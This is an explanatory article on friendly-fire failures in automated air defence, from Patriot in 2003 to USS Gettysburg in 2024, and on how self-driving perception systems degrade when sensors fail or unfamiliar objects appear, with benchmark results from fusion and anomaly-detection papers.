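In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, to investigate how the crews had made these mistakes. Vane was troubled by what he called their "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

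Hawley traced the problem back decades. When Patriot entered service in the early 1980s, operators controlled it largely by hand. Engineers automated more functions as threats became more complex, until the crew's main job was to supervise a computer. Designers had paid little attention to which tasks this left for people, or whether people could reasonably do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include these warnings.

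Habits in the Patriot branch made this worse. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 reinforced a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised air battles as drills to memorise, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and were rewarded in evaluations for performing the drills well. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

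Psychologists call the result automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its record justifies. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do.

His explanation fits the Tornado well, because the British inquiry independently found that the computer would probably have dropped the missile label after a short delay. It is harder to test against White's Hornet, because little about that case is public. A study of two accidents also can't show how often more sceptical crews would have held fire against real missiles. The same crews, with the same habits of trust, had eight confirmed successes and one probable one against the nine Iraqi missiles, none of which did any damage.

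Giving people more control therefore made sense only if they had better information than the computer. In December 2024, the crew of an American warship mistook two friendly jets for missiles, even though people rather than a computer made the decision to fire.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, it fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and they survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

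The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation on 4 December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that investigators found several types of intermittent fault in the ship's IFF. Sometimes the display showed stale information or no Mode 5 replies. At other times, IFF data failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that pools radar tracks from ships and aircraft. When that happens, a friendly aircraft's reply can reach the ship without appearing beside the aircraft's track.

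Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted investigation, reports that the ship logged an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the preceding week. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours. Nobody reported them to the strike group, so the admiral's staff didn't know that their air-defence ship had trouble recognising friendly aircraft.

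Link 16, which the jets could use to report their positions and identities, was also unreliable. It was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Zulu, according to Marine Corps Times. In the final minutes, the ship had to reduce its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead was also having problems.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights an air battle, and that its operators were unaware of the IFF fault. Operators who know that the IFF display is failing can disregard a missing reply, but if they believe it is working, they will count the missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

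The crew also wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and this belief led them to misidentify the jets. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and anti-ship missiles at the group for hours. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, an unidentified track heading for the carrier was almost certainly hostile. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the investigation as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

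Events then moved too fast for anyone to correct the errors. Gettysburg detected the two tracks at 23:23 and fired the first missile within about two minutes. The leading jet was slowing for its approach at 300 knots, and its crew had checked in with the carrier's controllers and switched off its electronic warfare equipment for landing. The ship fired again about 40 seconds after the first missile.

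Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior intervenes, but the battle watch captain on the carrier gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew had fired the second missile too soon after the first for most of that delay to matter, but they had also targeted a third Super Hornet, which they didn't fire at.

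### How much was the captain's fault?

The investigation mainly blamed Gettysburg's commanding officer. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and found that crew members throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that people elsewhere in the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

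Part of the reason was that the ships' crews barely knew each other's habits. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Its crew took little part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen and, Shukla reports, had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters. The captain later told investigators that he was surprised when jets returning from the strike received new orders to defend the group, and had raised his concern with his superiors.

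U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. A better-prepared crew might well have caught the error that night, but other crews were working with the same IFF defect. One senior officer told reporters that the problem had turned up "across the board", on other ships as well as cruisers, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in the Aegis system.

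Before the Navy released its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, but the official findings support him on the reduced radar coverage and the poor handling of IFF data.

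Eyer also described a safeguard in which the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch, and the missile system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. But if the ship's own software loses a friendly aircraft's reply, the safeguard allows the launch, just as it would if the aircraft had not replied.

Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. The cause is not publicly known. If the reports are right, a human pilot chose the targets, so the case concerns identification and offers little evidence about automated air defence.

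### When the airliner's transponder was working

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. An analyst told Texas Standard that the people watching the display thought they were seeing an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

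One operator nevertheless reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team thought that he had probably left his IFF equipment set to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airfield from which the airliner had taken off. He could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground and wrongly attached it to the airliner's track. A better transponder on the airliner would not have helped, because the existing one was already sending the correct reply.

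The false report of a descent was a separate error, since the display gave the correct altitude. Fogarty's investigation suggested that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compares the case with a disaster near Gela, Sicily, in 1943, when Allied gunners fired on transport planes carrying their own paratroops. The gunners had endured two days of air attacks, and the transports arrived just after a German raid. The essay argues that the gunners would probably have fired even if a warning had reached them, since "under stress, the gunners saw what they expected to see."

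Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was also transmitting normally when an Iranian air-defence unit shot it down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was on alert for an American attack after firing missiles at US forces in Iraq. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission.

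If that account is right, the radar detected a real aircraft but the system placed it on the wrong path. Such an error is harder to notice than a lost sensor because the screen still looks normal. But the account comes from the state whose forces shot the aircraft down, and Canada and Ukraine, which lost citizens on the flight, rejected the final report as inadequate.

### Taking an enemy for a friend

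Mistaking a hostile aircraft for a friendly one can also be deadly. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. Early reports, citing US officials, said that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone that was returning at about the same time. Other early accounts suggested that it had flown too low for the base to detect, which would mean that nobody misidentified it.

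If the first explanation is correct, the error at Tower 22 was the reverse of the one on Gettysburg. The cruiser's crew believed that all their aircraft were back, so unidentified tracks looked hostile. The defenders at Tower 22 were expecting one of their own drones, so an unidentified drone would have looked friendly. A rule that treats every silent object as hostile would have guarded against the Tower 22 error but made the Gettysburg error more likely.

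The table sorts the cases by where the failure occurred.

| Case | Identification signal | Classification | Shared picture | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | None; fault unknown to the aircrew | Software labelled it an anti-radiation missile | Battery connected only by radio relay | Crew trusted the label and fired within the rules |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Not public | Two batteries took it for a ballistic missile | Not public | Soldiers violated launch procedures |
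| F-16 and Patriot battery, 2003 | Pilot had only a warning that a radar was targeting him | Pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi | Not public | Pilot fired on the battery |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF display stale, missing or not matched to tracks | System showed "unknown"; crew decided on cruise missiles | Link 16 unreliable, radar coverage reduced | Captain fired; no cease-fire order for almost five minutes |
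| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Reportedly a fighter pilot's |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Civilian code sent correctly | Crew attached a military code from elsewhere | Correct altitude available but misread | Captain fired on a supposed F-14 |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Sent normally | Misaligned launcher showed a false direction, by Iran's account | Operator could not reach his command centre | Operator fired without permission |
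| Tower 22, 2024 | Not public | Possibly taken for a returning US drone | Drone possibly never detected | Defenders did not stop it |

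## What happens to machine perception when a sensor drops out?

A missing IFF reply misleads an air-defence crew most when they believe their equipment is working. The software in a self-driving car can make a similar mistake when a sensor stops supplying data. Many such cars combine cameras with lidar, and in tests, a car that loses its lidar often detects almost nothing, even though its cameras still work.

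*MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar detector. With both sensors, it scored 68.5 out of 100. A version trained on cameras alone scored 35.6. When the researchers removed the lidar data from the two-sensor version, it scored 0.5, although all six cameras were still working.

These scores are mAP, or mean average precision. A detector scores high if it finds most objects in each of ten classes, places them within a few metres of their true positions and raises few false alarms. The tests use nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The recording car also carried radar, which the detectors in this section don't use.

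### Building a shared map

BEVFusion combines data from its sensors on a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground around the car as seen from above. It builds the map in six steps.

1. A neural network turns each camera image into features, which are lists of numbers describing edges, textures and parts of objects.
2. An image shows the direction of an object but not its distance. The network therefore estimates how likely each part of the image is to lie at each of many distances, and spreads the features along the line of sight accordingly.
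3. The software flattens the result into a camera map of the ground.
4. Lidar measures distance directly. The software sorts its points into small cells, extracts features from them and flattens these into a second map on the same grid.
5. The fusion step joins the two maps. BEVFusion uses concatenation, which means stacking the camera features and lidar features for each cell into one longer list, and then processes the list with further network layers.
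6. A final network reads the joined map and outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score.

The distance estimates in step 2 limit the accuracy of the camera map. If the network estimates that a cyclist is 30 metres away when the true distance is 24 metres, it puts the cyclist's features in the wrong cell. During training, the later layers can correct this by relying on lidar for position and on the cameras mainly for recognising objects.

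### Why losing a sensor can be worse than never having it

A much simplified version of one unit in step 5 shows how this reliance causes trouble. Let L and C be the strength of the lidar and camera evidence for an object in one cell. The unit computes

output = max(0, 0.9 × L + 0.3 × C − 0.5)

The numbers are invented, but training could easily produce this pattern, because lidar measures position more accurately than cameras do. If both sensors detect the object, L and C are 1 and the output is 0.7. Without the cameras, the output falls to 0.4, which may still be enough for a detection. Without lidar, the sum is negative and the output is 0, so the network misses the object. A network trained on cameras alone would have learned a larger weight for C or a smaller number to subtract.

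The results for BEVFusion fit this explanation. Without cameras it scored 61.8, not far below the 64.7 of a version trained on lidar alone. Only the loss of lidar was catastrophic. In another task, labelling the road surface, crossings and pavements on the map, losing the cameras did more harm. BEVFusion scored 62.7 with both sensors, 36.7 without lidar and only 4.1 without cameras, whereas a lidar-only version scored 48.6. Which sensor matters most to a network therefore depends on the task as well as the hardware.

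The usual way to simulate a lost sensor is to replace its data with zeros, because the network needs some input. But zeros also appear in the lidar maps used for training, where they usually mean that nothing in that area reflected a pulse. To the network, a map full of zeros therefore probably resembles an empty scene more than a broken sensor.

Evidence from partial failures supports the same conclusion. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues restricted the lidar to a 120-degree sector, a third of the full circle. BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 22.0, or 32% of its original value. That is roughly what one would expect if it detected objects normally inside the sector and almost nothing outside it, even though the cameras still covered the whole circle.

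Earlier fusion systems were more fragile still. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BEVFusion* that many of them used lidar points to select which parts of the images to process, so they could produce no detections without lidar. Their own system, which has the same name as the one above, builds its camera map without lidar, but it still scored 0.0 when Park and colleagues ran the published code with the lidar removed. The large gains that Liang and colleagues reported came from models trained on simulated lidar faults, which probably explains the difference.

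### Removing sensors during training

The most direct remedy is to train the network with sensors missing. Ge and colleagues trained their detector, MetaBEV, on cameras alone a third of the time, on lidar alone another third, and on both for the rest. Each cell of MetaBEV's map gathers features from whichever sensors are available, so the detector doesn't need zeros in place of missing data. But with ordinary training it scored only 2.9 without lidar. Training with missing sensors raised that to 39.0, so it mattered far more than the flexible design.

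With both sensors working, this training raised MetaBEV's detection score slightly, from 67.4 to 68.0, but lowered its road-labelling score from 70.4 to 68.5. Longer training recovered some of this loss. Another drawback does not appear in the comparison with ordinary training. The same design trained only on cameras scored 49.4, about ten points more than MetaBEV achieved after losing its lidar. One network that must handle every combination of sensors seems to handle the hardest one less well than a network trained only for that combination.

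A manufacturer could install a separate camera-only network as a backup, but it would then have a second system to test. The car would need more computing power and a reliable way to decide when to switch.

### Averaging instead of stacking

A second remedy is to average the camera and lidar feature maps instead of concatenating them. Concatenation puts each sensor's features in separate positions, so a missing sensor leaves a gap in the input to later layers. Averaging combines the features in the same positions, so later layers receive a map of the same size, with the same kind of content, whichever sensors are working.

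*UniBEV* (2023) compared the approaches and found weighted averaging more robust than concatenation. The averaging weights let the network rely more on one sensor for some features and more on the other for the rest. UniBEV scored 35.0 without lidar, 58.2 without cameras and 64.2 with both. The score with both sensors was about four points below BEVFusion's.

*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tried unweighted averaging of lidar and camera features. If a lidar feature is 8 and the matching camera feature is 6, the average is 7, but if a dead camera supplies 0, the average drops to 4 and the object looks faint. When a sensor is missing, the method therefore skips the average and passes the working sensor's map through unchanged. This works only if something tells the software which sensor has failed.

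The change requires little training, since the researchers left the networks that process raw sensor data unchanged and retrained the rest for only three passes through an expanded dataset. The retrained model performed well without cameras, scoring 64.5, but poorly without lidar, scoring 20.0. The score without lidar is far better than BEVFusion's 1.1 in the same tests, but well short of UniBEV's. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV's advantage comes from how it builds the camera map, before any averaging. If so, improving the fusion step can recover only part of the performance lost when lidar fails.

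### Choosing between separate decoders

Park and colleagues tried to stop faults in one sensor from contaminating information from the other. Their detector, MoME, has three decoders, the networks that turn features into boxes around objects. One uses only camera features, one uses only lidar features, and one uses both. For each possible object, a selector examines the features around its location and chooses one decoder. If a car's lidar loses its view to the rear, the car can use the camera decoder for objects behind it and the joint decoder for those ahead.

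With lidar restricted to the 120-degree sector, MoME scored 50.6, more than twice BEVFusion's 22.0. The selector sent 62% of candidate objects to the camera decoder, close to the two thirds of the circle that had no lidar. It added only 4 milliseconds to a processing time of 270, because each object goes through one decoder. The method adds more work in training, which takes separate stages for the decoders and the selector.

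*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual version of the same idea. It estimates each sensor's uncertainty in every cell and gives the less certain sensor less weight. If the estimated variance is 1 for lidar and 4 for the camera, and the two are otherwise equal, lidar gets 80% of the weight. The researchers also randomly removed sensors during training. MambaFusion kept 67.3% of its mAP (about 50 points) without lidar and 85.2% (about 64 points) without cameras.

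| Detector | Tested by | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Ge and colleagues | 68.5 | 0.5 | 61.8 |
| BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| UniBEV | Park and colleagues | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | Ge and colleagues | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | Park and colleagues | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| CMT | Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch* | 70.1 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
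| MoME | Park and colleagues | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| MambaFusion | Narayanan and colleagues | 74.9 | about 50 | about 64 |

The two rows for CMT, another fusion detector, show very different results without lidar. Li and colleagues used the publicly released trained weights, while Park and colleagues reproduced the results from the released code. The most likely explanation is that only one of the models was trained on examples without lidar. A buyer therefore can't tell from a detector's name alone how it will perform when a sensor fails.

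MambaFusion has the best score without lidar, but it also combines several successive frames, which may account for part of its lead. Narayanan and colleagues write that its performance preserves "essential safety margins", but their experiment doesn't support that, because they measured detections on recorded drives and didn't test whether a car would brake in time. The same one-third loss of mAP could come mostly from missing distant parked cars or mostly from missing pedestrians about to cross.

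### Losing some of the cameras

Cars without lidar have less to fall back on when a sensor fails. In *M²-Occ*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-only system that divides the space around the car into half-metre blocks and predicts which are occupied, and by what. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of blocks both occupied and predicted to be, as a percentage of those that are either. These scores can't be compared with mAP.

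The standard system's IoU fell from 31.2 with all six cameras to 27.7 with one missing, 20.0 with three missing and 13.6 with five missing. The drop also depended on which camera failed. Losing the front or rear camera cut the IoU to about 24, while losing the front-left camera cut it only to 29.8.

Neighbouring cameras overlap slightly at the edges. The researchers' repair uses this overlap to estimate the missing camera's features, then adjusts the result towards typical features for each class, such as cars or vegetation. The repair improved the system's estimates of where things were much more than its ability to classify them. With three cameras missing, it raised IoU from 20.0 to 26.2, recovering more than half of the loss. A second score, which also requires the right class, rose only from 10.0 to 11.7, compared with 17.2 when every camera was working.

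Filling in a missing view can also worsen results for small objects. With the rear camera missing, the repair raised the score for road surface from 28.1 to 34.2 but lowered the score for pedestrians from 8.7 to 6.0. The overlap between camera views contains part of the road but little or nothing of a person standing in the middle of the missing view. On a second camera-only system, pedestrian scores improved, but they improved almost as much when no camera was missing, so little of the gain can be attributed to filling in the missing view.

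The repair also slows processing, which took 0.50 seconds on a workstation graphics card with all cameras working, 0.77 seconds with one missing and 1.25 seconds with five missing. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in 1.25 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the delay would still grow as more cameras failed.

### When every sensor fails at once

All of these remedies need at least some sensor data to keep arriving. MetaBEV and UniBEV accept input from cameras, lidar or both, but have no mode for when both are missing. SB-BEVFusion's rules define the same three cases. MoME would still have to pick one of its three decoders, and none of them would have any data to decode. MambaFusion carries some information over from earlier frames, but Narayanan and colleagues tested the loss of only one type of sensor at a time. M²-Occ repairs a missing camera view using neighbouring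 views, so it would have nothing to work from if all six cameras failed.

The exception is ModalPatch, an add-on that Li and colleagues designed for brief sensor dropouts. It stores features from the last six frames and uses them to predict the features missing from the current one. It then estimates how unreliable each prediction is and reduces the influence of the least reliable parts. It can be added to an existing detector without retraining the detector.

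The researchers tested ModalPatch by dropping each sensor's data at random. At a drop rate of 30%, CMT scored 42.9 alone and 58.8 with ModalPatch. At 50%, the scores were 27.2 and 44.2. BEVFusion gained much less at 50%, rising from 27.7 to 31.4. ModalPatch slowed processing by about 8% on average, from 5.3 frames per second to 4.9.

Because the cameras and lidar failed independently, a 50% drop rate means both were missing in about a quarter of frames. The paper shows examples of such frames in which the detectors alone produced nothing meaningful but ModalPatch still recovered some objects. It gives no separate score for these frames, so it isn't clear how well the method works when both sensors drop out.

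Random dropping also produces mostly short gaps. Even at the 50% rate, the chance that a given three frames in a row are all completely blank is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. A severed cable or failed power supply produces one long gap, during which ModalPatch has to base new predictions on its earlier ones, so errors build up. Past frames can help a car stay in its lane for a moment while it slows down, but they can't make it safe to continue, because they can't show a child who steps out from behind a van after the sensors go dark.

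### Failures that nobody reports

In a flagged failure, the car receives a signal that a sensor is missing or faulty. For example, if a cable comes loose, the data stops and the software can switch to another mode. In a silent failure, data keeps arriving in the right format but no longer describes the scene properly. Dirt may cover a lens, a knock may turn a camera slightly, or a fault may make a camera send the same frame repeatedly.

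Most of the remedies above deal with flagged failures and help much less with silent ones. Essl and colleagues also tested the models on camera and lidar data from different moments. They reported the results as NDS, the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. In the most severe version, BEVFusion's score fell from 70.3 to 46.8 and SB-BEVFusion's from 69.7 to 47.1, so the training that had helped SB-BEVFusion handle a missing sensor gave it almost no protection against unsynchronized data.

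Bad data can be worse than no data. SB-BEVFusion scored 35.7 NDS in the most severe version of a test labelled "camera fog", but 69.6 with the cameras removed. If the simulated fog affected only the images, switching the cameras off would have almost doubled the score. The gain would be smaller if the simulation also degraded the lidar, as real fog does. In either case, the software had no flag to trigger the switch.

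A small shift in a camera's direction is even harder to notice, because every image remains sharp. A one-degree turn displaces an object that is 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres on the map. Narayanan and colleagues simulated a one-degree turn combined with a 10-centimetre shift. One version of their detector lost 5.3 points of NDS (the nuScenes detection score), while a version with a module that learns to realign the two maps lost 3.2.

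A detector's confidence may not fall when its data goes bad. The confidence score measures how closely the features resemble those of a class in the training data, and the network usually isn't trained to judge whether the sensor is working. A frozen camera, for example, can supply a clear picture of an empty crossing. The detector may be right about the picture, and its confidence justified, but the picture could be five seconds old and the crossing may no longer be empty.

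A detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws around objects, so a missed object doesn't produce a low score that could be used as a warning. After a lidar failure, the few remaining detections could all have high scores while most of the traffic is absent from the map.

Confidence scores from different networks may not be comparable either. Park and colleagues replaced MoME's selector with a simple rule that accepted whichever decoder was most confident. With every sensor working normally, mAP was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single joint decoder. The three decoders had learned separately, so a high score from one could mean less than a moderate score from another. A car that chose its backup system by confidence could therefore pick the wrong one even when all its sensors were working.

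MoME's selector avoids that mistake, but it was trained on complete failures, in which one sensor's data was absent. When the lidar was gone, it sent 92% of objects to the camera decoder. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the joint decoder, slightly more than in clear conditions, so it barely reacted to data that was degraded but still arriving. Using the joint decoder may have been the right choice, since MoME outscored the other detectors tested in that fog.

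Simple checks can expose some silent failures. Timestamps reveal a late or repeated frame, and a sudden drop in the number of lidar points suggests a blocked sensor. The effects of fog and low sun are harder to detect, because a washed-out image may accurately show the scene. Comparing sensors helps if the car has different kinds, but a car with only cameras has to assess their condition largely from their images.

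In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the camera-based driver-assistance software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. The inquiry followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The agency was concerned that the software that monitors the cameras might not detect poor visibility, or might not warn the driver in time to take over.

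## What does a classifier do with an object it was never trained on?

Even when its sensors work, a car can recognise only the kinds of object its software was trained on. Most perception software uses a closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. It therefore gives an unknown object a wrong label, often with a high confidence score. A classifier that is part of a detector may instead treat the object as background and report nothing.

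### Why a wrong label can look certain

Suppose a classifier has three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. For each image it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class) = e^(logit of that class) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all the classes

The table applies this to a real cyclist and to a runaway shopping trolley, with invented logits.

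| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, logits | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cyclist, probabilities | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Trolley, logits | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Trolley, probabilities | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

The trolley fits every class badly, and each of its logits is five points lower than the cyclist's. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the software classifies the trolley as a cyclist with the same 93.6% confidence. Because the three class probabilities must add up to 100%, the classifier cannot output "none of these". Even if all three logits were equal, the software would still pick a class, at 33.3% confidence.

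Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, measured how often a detector gives an unknown object a known label. They tested a detector trained on 20 classes on everyday photographs containing 15,704 objects outside those classes. The detector placed a candidate box over 67.3% of these objects and gave every object it boxed a known label. It labelled trucks as cars 66% of the time.

Calling a truck a car does little harm, since the two behave alike, but other substitutions are worse. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) put objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and recorded them with lidar. The networks they tested tended to label these objects, with high confidence, as ordinary parts of the scene.

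### When the detector reports nothing

A detector has to find objects as well as classify them, and most of any image contains no object of interest. Engineers therefore train it to treat every region that annotators left unmarked as background. Some of those regions contain unknown objects. If a training image contains an unmarked ladder, the detector learns to ignore ladders.

Many detectors also score each class separately and discard any box whose best score is below a cutoff. The trolley might score 0.08 for car, 0.05 for pedestrian and 0.12 for cyclist. With a cutoff of 0.3, the software draws no box, and its output is the same as for an empty road.

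Adding an "unknown" label doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave their detector one extra output for anything outside its 20 classes, which covered both unknown objects and background. Almost all the previously mislabelled objects then received the new label. But the detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and patches of background scored higher than real objects, with a median of 0.84 against 0.69. This limit removed 61.1% of the unknown objects, and the detector reported only 0.52% of them, or about 82 out of 15,704. The researchers think background probably scored higher because it clearly matches no known class, whereas an unknown zebra looks rather like a horse.

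Reversing the ranking alone raised that share to 37.6%. The finished system, NEST, reached 43.5% by separately scoring how well each box fits an object of any kind. Most of the objects missing from the earlier output had therefore been located and then discarded.

A missed object is harder to notice than a mislabelled one. A truck labelled as a car still appears on the autonomous vehicle's map with a position and speed, so the vehicle can brake for it. Its label may flicker between frames, which engineers can look for in the logs. Searching a fleet's recordings for low-confidence detections won't find a missed object, so someone has to compare the output with the raw images or another sensor.

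### Scores for spotting unknown objects

In open-set recognition, a classifier can also answer that an object fits none of its classes. It usually scores how unfamiliar the input is and answers "unknown" when the score passes a threshold. This extends the reject option from ambiguous inputs to unfamiliar ones.

The simplest score is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability. In the example, the trolley and the cyclist both score 0.064, so no threshold can separate them.

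The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of e^(logit) over all the classes)

The cyclist's energy is −5.07 and the trolley's is −0.07. A higher value means a less familiar object, so a threshold of −2 would flag only the trolley. This works only if unknown objects produce low logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

A third kind of score measures distance in feature space, using the features that a network computes before the logits. Suppose there are only two features, and the average car is at (0, 0), the average pedestrian at (4, 0) and the average cyclist at (0, 4). A trolley at (3, 4) is closest to the cyclists but 3 units from their centre. If nearly all real cyclists lie within 1.5 units, the trolley is an outlier. The Mahalanobis distance, a common version, also allows for classes that are more spread out in some directions than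 in others. These scores can miss the trolley, because a network trained to separate three classes may discard the details that make it different and so place it among the cyclists.

Researchers use two main measures to compare these scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown item gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. Random guessing would get 50%, and perfect separation would get 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of known items wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

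Many papers also report average precision (AP), the share of flagged items that are truly unknown, averaged over different thresholds. Unlike AUROC and the false-positive rate, AP gets worse when unknown items are rare. On one road-scene test in *OoDDINO* (2025), maximum softmax had a good AUROC of 93.1% but a false-positive rate of 23.3% and an AP of only 26.8%.

### How a 99% score produces hundreds of false alarms

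*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.26% and a false-positive rate of 3.3% on the STU test set. Both figures are for individual lidar points, not whole objects.

If the car checks 20 familiar objects in each frame, at 10 frames a second, it makes 720,000 checks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, 23,760 of them are false alarms. If one unknown object appears during that hour and stays in view for five seconds, the car checks it 50 times and flags it about 48 times, so there are about 500 false alarms for every true one.

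Combining frames has limited benefit because the same odd shadow can cause the same error in every frame. Suppose each familiar object also stays in view for five seconds, so that the car passes 14,400 of them an hour. If errors repeat in every frame, 475 of these objects trigger false alarms each hour, or about eight a minute. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%.

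The system also performed much worse on whole objects than its AUROC suggests. After grouping the flagged points into objects, it found only about a quarter of the unknown ones. Its combined score for misses and false alarms implies that around six in ten of the objects it reported were false.

### Anomaly segmentation

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel in an image an unfamiliarity score. Blum and colleagues created Fishyscapes, an early benchmark for it, and Chan and colleagues followed in 2021 with SegmentMeIfYouCan. Both benchmarks test networks that were trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a set of street images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between the synthetic objects in Fishyscapes and the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan's main track, which were already in the photographs. Synthetic objects may be easier to detect, because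 their edges or lighting can reveal that they were added. Fishyscapes also has a part called Lost and Found, which contains real obstacles that researchers placed on roads.

Simple scores do badly on these tests. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates of 72% for maximum softmax and 87% for Mahalanobis distance on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. Newer methods also train the network on stand-ins for unknown objects, often cut from other photographs and pasted into street scenes.

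Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this teaches networks to look for strange textures. A traffic cone has a familiar texture but is dangerous in the middle of a lane. They therefore made about 6,000 training images by moving objects already in the street scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, an older test.

On the anomaly track, LARAD scored 96.6% average precision with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. A 2024 method called UNO had the lowest false-positive rate among the methods compared, at 2.0%. In a million-pixel image, a 2.5% rate means up to 25,000 wrongly flagged pixels. LARAD's false alarms included a carriage and distant mountains.

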